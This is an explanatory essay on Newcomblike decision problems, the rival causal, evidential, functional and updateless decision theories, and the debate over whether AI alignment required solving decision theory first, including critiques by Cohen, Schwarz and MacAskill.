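# Acting on Unproved Decision Theory in AI Alignment Research

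## What are these intuitions, and what does it mean to act on them without proof?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. For most everyday choices, the leading theories give the same answer. They give different answers when something in the world depends on how the agent decides, beyond what its act causes, as when someone has predicted the choice in advance or a copy of the agent faces the same choice elsewhere. Philosophers call these Newcomblike problems, after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money.

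For decades, mostly philosophers studied the puzzle. From about 2009, people interested in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) began to treat it as an engineering problem. Anyone can copy a program, and anyone who has its source code can try to predict what it will do, so an AI system might routinely face situations that humans meet only in thought experiments. These researchers formed strong views about the right choice in such situations. They then picked research topics, proposed designs and sometimes changed their own behaviour based on those views, often before anyone had proved them and sometimes before anyone had stated them exactly.

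### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor with a good record examined you and guessed what you would do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing you do now can change the contents.

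One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich, while two-boxers note that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.

A little arithmetic shows where these arguments separate. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by what you would expect to be true if you learned you had done it, which gives:

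- opaque box only: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, or $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

One box has the higher value whenever p exceeds 0.5005. At p = 0.9 the comparison is $900,000 against $101,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would cause, so p doesn't affect the choice. If you think the million is in the box with probability q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes even when the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and usually gets $1,000.

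In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor's accuracy is 0.51, which is lower than many people expect. Nozick thought it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct", and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes.

The EDT calculation also depends on a condition that people seldom state. The condition, which Neal (2026) sets out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, is that nothing you know about yourself changes your estimate of the predictor's accuracy in your own case. Suppose the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and the contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, however good the predictor's overall record.

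### A copy in the next room

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy raises the same difficulty without a predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, give a version with matching sums of money in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, each knowing that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

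Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects. Her twin defects for the same reason, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating would be excellent evidence that her twin had cooperated too.

The dilemma matches the two-box problem exactly. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, redescribed it so that defecting means taking a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it, while cooperating puts a million dollars in your partner's opaque box. The copy takes the predictor's place. If m is the probability that the other player chooses as you do, the EDT calculation is the same as above with m in place of p, so under EDT you cooperate when m exceeds 0.5005.

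### What the four theories recommend

Under CDT, you should judge an act by what it would cause. Your choice cannot affect yesterday's prediction or what your copy does, so you take both boxes and defect against your copy. Defenders of CDT grant that they end up poorer, and some answer that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Under EDT, you should judge an act by what you would expect to be true if you learned you had done it. This favours taking one box and cooperating. The usual objection is that EDT agents also respond to correlations they cannot exploit. If a lesion caused both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself did no harm, an EDT agent would, on the standard reading, give up smoking to avoid the bad news that it has the lesion.

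*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) contrasts EDT and CDT by the probabilities they use. Both theories multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results. EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of a state of the world s given that you do a. CDT uses P(s | do(a)), the probability of s if an outside intervention set your act to a, overriding whatever normally causes it.

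Functional decision theory (FDT) tries to justify both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 though neither causes the other's answer. An FDT agent therefore takes one box and cooperates with her copy, but she smokes, because the lesion does not run or predict her decision procedure. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full specification of FDT needs an account of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output from the one it gives. Critics such as Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*,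 dispute the theory on other grounds.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Under UDT, you should act as you would have committed to acting based on your prior beliefs, without first updating on what you have observed. You again take one box and cooperate, but UDT differs most from CDT and EDT after you have received information. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor asks you for money and would have paid you if a coin had landed the other way.

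Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, had a bug. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea, illustrates it with an example. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.0 chooses an action for each observation separately, so an agent that expects it would have chosen $10 on the other result may choose $10 too. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation, and the best policy is to choose $20 either way.

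### How philosophers divide

Professional philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, in the most recent survey, from 2020, 31.19 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards one box, 39.03 percent accepted or leaned towards two, and 30.81 percent gave some other answer. Respondents could endorse more than one option. The percentages cover 1,071 people, and another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

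Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. Among 48 decision theorists in the same survey, 21 percent favoured one box and 73 percent favoured two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, reports these figures and calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong here". The sample is small, and a majority doesn't prove that two-boxing is right. But alignment researchers who built on one-boxing went against most of these specialists, and had no consensus to rely on in place of a proof. Two-boxers have no consensus either, as Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without agreement.

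### From a verbal argument to a theorem

No theorem by itself will settle which choice is rational, because people disagree about what makes a choice rational. Given a theory and a description of the case, a proof can show which act follows or which kind of agent ends up richer. Four degrees of formality matter here, and the claim that agents who think alike do well to cooperate can be stated at each of them.

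The intuition begins as a verbal argument. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the agent reflects that her twin is reasoning exactly as she is, so they will both act on the same conclusion. Many readers find this compelling, but it leaves open how alike the twins have to be and what exactly we are imagining when we suppose that their reasoning came out differently.

An exactly specified model fills such gaps with explicit assumptions. For example, it can assume that the players are identical deterministic programs, that they receive identical input, and that the payoffs are as above. Two people who disagree can then check each other's work. Some proposals only resemble such a model. Dai's 2009 post sets out its algorithm step by step but leaves the hard part, working out what would follow from each possible output, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Dai acknowledged this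 and listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

Modelling the players as identical programs yields a theorem under idealised assumptions. Identical deterministic programs with identical input must give identical output, so only joint cooperation and joint defection can occur. A program that cooperates earns $1,000,000, and a program that defects earns $1,000. The one-line proof is fragile, because a small difference in the input may void it. A defender of CDT can also accept the theorem and still defect, because the theorem ranks programs, while CDT ranks acts with the other player's act held fixed.

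Most people who find the argument attractive are thinking of agents who are similar but not identical. A theorem covers this case for one narrow version of the claim. If an EDT agent thinks the other player will match her choice with probability m, whether she cooperates or defects, she cooperates exactly when m exceeds 0.5005. This calculation, worked through earlier, doesn't require an exact copy. Whether two real people or two real AI systems match that often is an empirical question. Neal argues that the correct decision in the prisoner's dilemma as usually described is to defect.

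### Three ways of acting on an intuition

An intuition can steer what people study. The LessWrong entry calls getting these questions right "critical in building a safe artificial general intelligence", and reports that much UDT research concerns logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical facts not yet worked out. If the intuition is mistaken, researchers will have spent some years on misdirected mathematics, though part of it may prove useful anyway.

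Recommending a design or a policy commits other people to it. Dai's post is about what source code an AI should have, and a flaw in that code would appear in every copy. UDT, as described on LessWrong, can also favour carrying out a threat even when doing so harms the agent, provided that a reputation for following through deters people well enough that the agent rarely has to. Building that disposition into a machine on the strength of an argument is a serious step.

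People can also change their own conduct, for example in whether they vote. Jack Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 book of the same name, mentions elections among the places where realistic Newcomb problems might arise. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. A citizen who accepts this votes because like-minded citizens will reach the same decision by the same reasoning. Neal, applying CDT and setting aside the motives most voters actually have, concludes that the citizen should stay at home.

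### Five verdicts

When someone formalises or tests one of these intuitions, the result falls into one of five categories. The examples all come from the cases above.

| Verdict | What would count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A proof or experiment establishes the claim in the case its proponents meant, on terms they had already accepted. | CDT recommends both boxes at every level of predictor accuracy. |
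| Confirmed under added assumptions | The claim holds once someone adds a condition that the informal argument left out. | EDT recommends one box when p exceeds 0.5005, provided that Neal's condition on self-knowledge holds. |
| Revised | The claim fails as stated, and a changed version that keeps its main point survives. | The coin case broke UDT 1.0, and UDT 1.1 replaced it. |
| Refuted | A counterexample or contrary proof defeats the claim, and no version that keeps its main point survives. | EDT and CDT conflict only when the predictor is almost certain to be right. |
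| Still unformalised | Nobody has stated the claim in definitions exact enough to prove or refute it. | FDT as a general theory, as Soares and Levinstein left it in 2017. |

Each verdict applies to a single claim, so one theory can receive several. Whether a change counts as an added assumption or a revision depends on what the proponents originally said, so it helps to read the first post or paper before the theorem. Added assumptions also vary greatly in how much they limit a result. If an assumption excludes the case that prompted the worry, the confirmation is worth little to anyone deciding what to do. For claims about how existing AI systems behave, a well-run experiment can substitute for a proof. A claim that nobody has formalised may well be true, but a sceptic has no agreed way to check it.

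## Why did some researchers say decision theory had to be solved before advanced AI was built?

The argument came from the Singularity Institute, a small organisation co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People there expected advanced AI to begin as a "seed AI", a program that would repeatedly rewrite its own code until it far surpassed human ability. Edge's biographical note *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* lists among his main concerns a "reflective decision theory" for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting themselves. Such a program will choose which changes to make using whatever decision theory it already has.

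Yudkowsky's own proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), was a forerunner of FDT, and he was slow to publish it. Wei Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* partly because TDT seemed unlikely to appear soon. Yudkowsky then posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he described as more a list of starting ideas than an explanation. In a long manuscript that followed, *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that a CDT or EDT agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent "on a large class of problems". For example, if you can irrevocably resolve to take one box before Newcomb's predictor examines you, the resolution causes her to fill the box, so even CDT tells you to make it.

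If a badly designed AI would adopt a better decision theory by itself, the research seems less urgent, because people hardly need to find that theory first.

### The argument, premise by premise

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, gave MIRI's fullest answer. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe with one poor decision at a critical moment.
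2. Tests cannot give high confidence in its decisions, because it may meet situations that its programmers never imagined.
3. Its builders therefore need to understand why its method of choosing works, which requires an exact statement of what the best decision is.
4. Neither EDT nor CDT supplies that statement.
5. A system that starts with a flawed theory will not reliably replace it with a good one.

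Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the limits of testing with a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Few people would dispute that testing has limits. The demand for an exact statement of the best decision is easier to resist, since engineers often build reliable things without a theory of the ideal case. Soares and Fallenstein reply that anyone who can't say what the best decision is in theory is "probably not ready" to build methods that look for it in practice. That is a judgement about research strategy, which no theorem could establish.

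Their case against EDT uses a blackmail example. An AI that trades stocks assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends the AI a message asking for $100 million in only two cases, when there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or when there is a scandal and it won't. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying can't change whether there is one. An AI disposed to pay loses about $100.2 million on average, while one disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million.

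A CDT agent refuses to pay in that case but fails in another, where the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is sure the AI will pay. Once the virus is released, paying is cheaper, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it if the AI were certain to refuse.

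### Why the AI might not repair itself

Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent and set it against its copy in a prisoner's dilemma, where joint cooperation pays each player 2 and joint defection pays each 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. After the copying, each agent regards the other's code as something it can't affect, so CDT recommends against the rewrite and both defect.

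A CDT agent with access to its own code would often stop following CDT, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2010. It would build an agent nicknamed Son-of-CDT rather than adopt UDT. Son-of-CDT takes account only of correlations that arise after the rewrite. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined it after the rewrite, and two if she worked from an older copy of its code.

Soares and Fallenstein devised a further case, Retro Blackmail, to show that the date matters. The researcher with the virus now holds the AI's original source code. The AI knows this and has one chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If it commits itself to refusing, anyone who studies the original code can work out that it would do so, and the researcher will leave it alone. A CDT agent, however, reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on what the stolen copy would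 do, which it cannot causally affect. If the copy would give in, he will release the virus regardless, and the agent is better off free to pay. Depending on how one draws the causal graph, the agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it, because refusing after an attack costs $50 million more than paying.

Retro Blackmail is a counterexample to the suggestion that the AI will fix the problem itself, at least for an AI that judges every proposed change by CDT. The example also depends on an honest blackmailer who predicts perfectly and obtained the AI's code at an early stage. It doesn't establish whether anything like that would happen to a real system.

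### The $9.99 argument

Looking back on the early years, Dai recalled a practical worry that an AI with the wrong decision theory might give in to threats from distant agents, lose a commitment race (in which each side tries to bind itself first), or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Yudkowsky described the worry about exploitation most concretely in a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher.

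In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the responder follows a logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's umbrella term for theories such as FDT and UDT, and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. A CDT proposer treats her policy as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent, because it would get nothing if it offered less.

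The CDT agent might prepare for this by building a successor that can't be bullied. But it expects that the LDT agent has already simulated its reasoning and will hold out for $9.99 whatever successor the CDT agent builds. The CDT agent believes none of its physical acts can change that policy. A submissive successor will earn a cent and a defiant one will earn nothing, so it builds the submissive one. The LDT agent foresaw this, which is why holding out pays. If the CDT agent could treat its own reasoning as what the LDT agent simulates, it would see that firmness makes the demand pointless. But a CDT agent doesn't count that connection as control, so it builds a successor with the same weakness.

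Cohen thought an aligned superintelligent CDT agent had a more than 99 percent chance of producing an "existential win", and that MIRI should move effort from decision theory to other problems, such as specifying goals that generalise. He asked why the agent couldn't make itself unexploitable before a rival appeared, if no other advanced AI existed yet. Yudkowsky answered that the rival would ignore the attempt, for the reason just given.

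Cohen then questioned which agents count as a CDT agent's "sons". Cohen argued that if the LDT agent punishes everything created after the first CDT agent, it punishes everyone, because some humans have already used CDT reasoning. If it treats some kinds of agent fairly, the CDT agent will build one of those. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself. Linda Linsefors added that a successor could hide its origins, so the LDT agent would need to know the successor's history. Cohen also argued that the first unbounded AI would secure a decisive advantage and prevent any challenger from existing, so that AI would never play the game.

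Cohen seems to have the stronger argument, at least about the first advanced AI. Yudkowsky's argument requires an LDT agent that can reconstruct its opponent's ancestry, has a reason to commit to a policy regardless of what its opponent is like now, and exists early enough to do harm. Yudkowsky also assumes that LDT recommends demanding $9.99, but nobody in the exchange derives this from a stated theory. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raises a similar objection to verdicts on Newcomblike problems in general.

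One of MIRI's own examples points the other way. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, and writes 9. The UDT agent predicts this and writes 1, so the player with the supposedly better theory and greater foresight gets the smaller share.

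Yudkowsky's position in 2018 was also milder than the slogan that decision theory must come first. He thought the first advanced AI should do a limited task, and said "you could plausibly get away with using a CDT agent" for it, as long as the agent thought only about things near in space, time and probability, lacked general superintelligence, and could not modify itself freely. He still thought researchers needed to understand LDT to know which restrictions to impose. He compared this to programming, where he would trust someone who understood a complex sorting method and chose a simpler one more than someone who knew only the simple one.

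### Understanding as the goal

MIRI's researchers were bothered that the leading decision theories give strange and inconsistent advice. This suggested to them that people misunderstand something basic about how decision-making works, and decision theory was a place where that confusion was easy to see. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said the main reason for studying decision theory had never been that someone might build CDT into an AI. The researchers were content for an AI to reason correctly by accident, provided the result was safe.

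Cohen's objections don't apply to this reason, since it doesn't depend on any rival AI. It is also harder to test. A critic of Bensinger replied that philosophers who defend CDT are usually making a claim about which choices are rational, from which we may learn little about how any mind or machine decides. They can agree that an AI should not follow CDT step by step. Similarly, many people accept that a moral theory could be correct even if it implies that we should deliberate in some other way.

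Bensinger thought CDT's advice was worse than that. He imagined someone who becomes a Son-of-CDT agent at 20. She would vote in concert with friends because of conversations they had after that birthday but ignore the childhood they had shared, and he saw no principled reason for the distinction. The critic doubted that she would respond to either, since changing only her own mind would not cause her friends to vote. Two careful people disagreed about what Son-of-CDT does in a simple case, so it is hard to accept that the algorithm is already well defined.

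### Who should do the philosophy?

The question of why the AI couldn't fix its own decision theory came up again when Eli Tyre asked on LessWrong why the Singularity Institute had given the subject such priority. A seed AI would presumably start with many flawed parts and improve them, and Tyre wanted to know why decision theory was different.

Retro Blackmail gives a reason to solve decision theory first if the AI evaluates new theories by its current one. But people don't change their minds about decision theory that way. They consider examples, notice tensions and revise their principles. Dai has argued that an AI should do the same, and judge a proposed theory by philosophical reasoning instead of by what CDT would recommend. Because progress in the subject is slow, Dai saw little chance that humans would solve all the relevant problems before AI took off.

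Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in 2012. He thought a program could in principle answer a philosophical question that its makers could not, but he considered any claim that a particular program would do so very unreliable. As an example, he asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have a program that would solve free will in a thousand CPU-years. Philosophical problems are hard, he argued, because we don't know which procedure would yield the right answer. If we did, we could probably work out the answer ourselves with little computing power.

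His objection is stronger against a program written line by line to settle one question than against a system that has learned to reason broadly, because developers can check the broader system's arguments on questions they do understand. Dai doesn't think delegation is safe either, and considers an AI that does philosophy badly a serious risk. For example, it might spend too long simulating a rival and so give the rival a reason to commit first.

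Soares and Fallenstein considered a compromise in which the AI works out what decision theory humans would have wanted if they had had more time to think. The builders would still have to trust the system to make that judgement. They would also have to give it some way of choosing in the meantime, and even causal decision theory does not specify how to identify "the agent's action" in a machine made of transistors that can overheat.

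There may also be no single correct decision theory for the AI to find. In the debate that followed Tyre's question, one participant suggested that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, because a CDT agent and an EDT agent would modify themselves into different things however intelligent they were. On this view, the sensible aim is to build an AI that avoids relying on any decision theory its users might reject on reflection, and that helps them think through which to accept. An opponent thought it extremely likely that greater intelligence would have at least some tendency to make agents cooperate with their copies. He expected agents to settle into a few broad families of theory, much as people with different prior beliefs come to agree as they see more evidence, unless one of them has ruled something out completely.

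The same dispute has now reached language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment, found that training a model in games against copies of itself made it more favourable to CDT. Commenters disagreed about whether companies would correct this for commercial reasons. One expected companies to want AIs that coordinate well, while another thought this incentive would take them only as far as Son-of-CDT. A third replied that training a model to cooperate with its copies would probably push it towards EDT, FDT or UDT, because it already associates those theories with cooperation. If so, a model's decision theory may depend more on its training than on deliberate self-modification, unlike that of the seed AI MIRI had in mind.

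### Which premises have a proof?

The claims about catastrophe, testing and the need for an ideal theory are judgements about the world and research. The blackmail cases are short derivations showing that, given the set-up and the causal graph, CDT and EDT recommend what Soares and Fallenstein say they do. The derivations can't show that those recommendations are mistakes.

Theorems about self-modification mostly concern other questions. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes a proposition that an optimal agent with enough computing resources will not choose to modify itself if it requires a strict improvement to do so. The proposition assumes that the environment has no access to the agent except through its observations and actions. Newcomb's predictor and the researcher with the stolen code both violate that assumption, so the proof does not cover the cases that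 worried MIRI. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues examine when an agent would tamper with its own goals, and conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its present goals. A CDT agent could meet that condition and still build Son-of-CDT.

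More recent mathematics weakens the case against CDT. An agent facing Newcomb's predictor might suspect that it is in the predictor's simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the million to go into the real box. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated, then under CDT one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this to problems in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in complicated ways.

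They prove that when the dependence is smooth enough to differentiate, some assignment of beliefs makes every policy that is best in advance acceptable to CDT. Worse policies may be acceptable too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose well. When the dependence jumps abruptly, in some cases no reasonable assignment of beliefs works. The same idea might help with Retro Blackmail, because an agent that thought it might be the copy in the researcher's prediction would have a causal reason to commit to refusing. The claim that CDT agents can't repair themselves is therefore confirmed only under added assumptions, including one about where the agent thinks it is. No one has yet formalised the $9.99 argument.

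### How the programme fared

MIRI did not solve decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein were optimistic in their paper, but conceded that no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals existed. One method they tried searched for formal proofs of what would follow from each policy. If a program was hard-wired to choose "Low", the search could pick "Medium" as best even when "High" led to a better outcome, because anything follows from the false premise that the program chose something else.

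*Embedded Agency* (2019) widened the research by treating decision-making as one part of a larger problem, how to describe an agent that belongs to the world it reasons about. It contrasts this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that stands outside its environment. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski continues the work on tiling, the property of an agent that doesn't want to change its own decision procedure. He justifies this work on the grounds that powerful systems may gain access to their own code or weights, and that caution is worthwhile even if developers think they have ruled that out. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

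Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, still thinks the early investment in decision theory made sense. In MIRI's position fifteen years ago, he would have put quite a lot of effort into the problem in case it proved straightforward, which "so far" it has not. He says decision theory comes up in nearly every conversation he has about AI safety or strategy, and he thinks people who rely on economists' usual reasoning make bad predictions about the behavior of many copies of one AI. But he doesn't expect thinking harder about the problem to bring a quick breakthrough now.

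Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that people should understand the basic points but sees no need for a more sophisticated theory. He argues that predicting what AIs will do requires facts about the decision theories they might follow, and that a theory that works in extreme cases adds little. Habryka answers that smart people still disagree about the supposedly basic points, and that mathematicians study extreme cases because they are often easier than ordinary ones.

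## Have the verdicts on Newcomblike problems been derived from a precise theory?

MIRI's researchers proposed FDT to replace CDT and EDT. Its equation requires a description of everything that depends on the agent's decision, and nobody has found a general way to obtain one. Yudkowsky and Soares supplied the description for Newcomb's problem themselves, and their description determined the answer.

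### What FDT needs before it can give an answer

When an FDT agent imagines her decision function giving a different output, she also imagines changes to everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It doesn't include coincidences, so if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink.

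Logic determines the output of a fixed function. If the function outputs "one box", asking what would happen if it output "two boxes" means supposing that a mathematical fact is different, so functional decision theory (FDT) needs logical counterfactuals.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would take a false mathematical sentence and return the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They admit that they don't know how to define this operator, and replace it with a graph that someone gives to the agent. The agent then picks the action a that maximises

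E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G the graph and x what she has observed. For a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, they draw an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. One box is then worth $990,000 and two boxes $11,000. If you delete the arrow, the same equation recommends two boxes. The derivation is valid, but anyone who doubts one-boxing will doubt the arrow.

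They call working out such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They also consider a way around it, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor studied the function she really has. To make the prediction match her choice, she would have to imagine everyone predicting her real function as if it behaved like the other one, which is the original problem again.

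Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false. The comparison with conjectures works while an agent is unsure what her function will output, but less well for a program that can read its own code and prove things about what it will do.

### Proving that $10 is worse than $5

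Such a program might try to avoid counterfactuals by searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the program does this, it gets that much" and acting on what it finds. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how this can go wrong.

Löb's theorem is about formal systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, that can express facts about their own proofs. Löb showed that such a system can prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" only for sentences that it can already prove, though you might expect it to be able to prove this for any sentence.

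*Embedded Agency* gives the example of a program that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program spends a long but limited time searching for a proof that "if it takes $5 it gets x, and if it takes $10 it gets y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

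1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find.
2. Then the search succeeds and the program takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take $10. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true too.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. This reasoning needs only the program's code and the rules of the game, so the formal system can carry it out.
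6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. If the search is long enough, the program finds it and takes $5.

The program has made no logical error. S is true because the program never takes the $10, but we can't infer from S what would have happened if it had. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that a sensible person had picked up the $1, you might guess that someone nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she actually took the $100, she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead.

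The earlier program hard-wired to choose "Low" had a similar flaw, but here nobody hard-wired the bad choice. Löb's theorem is sometimes useful, since it also allows some programs to cooperate by proving things about each other. But the five-and-ten problem means that "use whatever you can prove" is not an adequate definition of logical counterfactuals for decision theory.

### Schwarz's objections

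Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the 2017 paper for a journal that rejected it, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that when mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT works the same way, then if it recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Soares and Levinstein's account of FDT, which *The Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020, also relies on subjunctive dependence.

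Suppose the agent instead stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while she imagines the false output. She is then certain of some premises and also certain that something they entail is false, so her beliefs violate the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed support from a theorem that derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies here, because it assumes coherent probabilities.

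The philosopher William MacAskill repeated the worry about probabilities in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and Abram Demski gave the best reply in the comments. Logical induction, a method developed at MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring an agent to know everything that follows from what she knows. This largely answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't provide the counterfactuals, and Demski said it had so far yielded only something closer to EDT. He thought the difficulty would be damning if any rival theory could avoid it, but doubted that one could. If physics is ultimately mathematics, a CDT agent who imagines acting differently is also imagining a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz sees nothing impossible in imagining a different act. When we imagine you taking one box, he says, we imagine a world in which your decision function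 outputs one box.

Schwarz also calls FDT's advice "insane". Suppose that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is not one of your options.

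A commenter called artifax defended FDT on the grounds that an FDT agent never faces this choice if the blackmailer never errs, and faces it less often than a CDT agent if he errs occasionally. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory does better in each decision problem, however the problem arose. He admits he can't prove this is the right test.

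Schwarz's other example is harder for FDT. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore tells you to have children. Artifax answered that FDT makes your existence more likely, while Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The answer depends on whether you count people who would never have been born, and no one in the exchange had a theory for deciding that.

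### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill asks you to choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she wrote a note telling you she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody else will learn what you did. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision function output "Left", the simulation would have output it too and there would be no bomb.

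MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell you to choose the option with the better outcome when you know for certain what each will bring. Demski replied that this objection is like a gambler complaining about a bet after losing at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Someone disposed to take Left almost never meets a bomb, while someone disposed to take Right pays $100 nearly every time. In advance, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

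Another commenter noticed that the example also leaves out what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty Left box, a real bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake, and you should take Right under UDT too. If she saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you care only about yourself, you would then take Right, since your choice matters to you only if you are real. UDT can't represent such selfish preferences, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

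MacAskill's more damaging objection, in my reader's terms a practical one, is that most predictors would not need to run your decision function.

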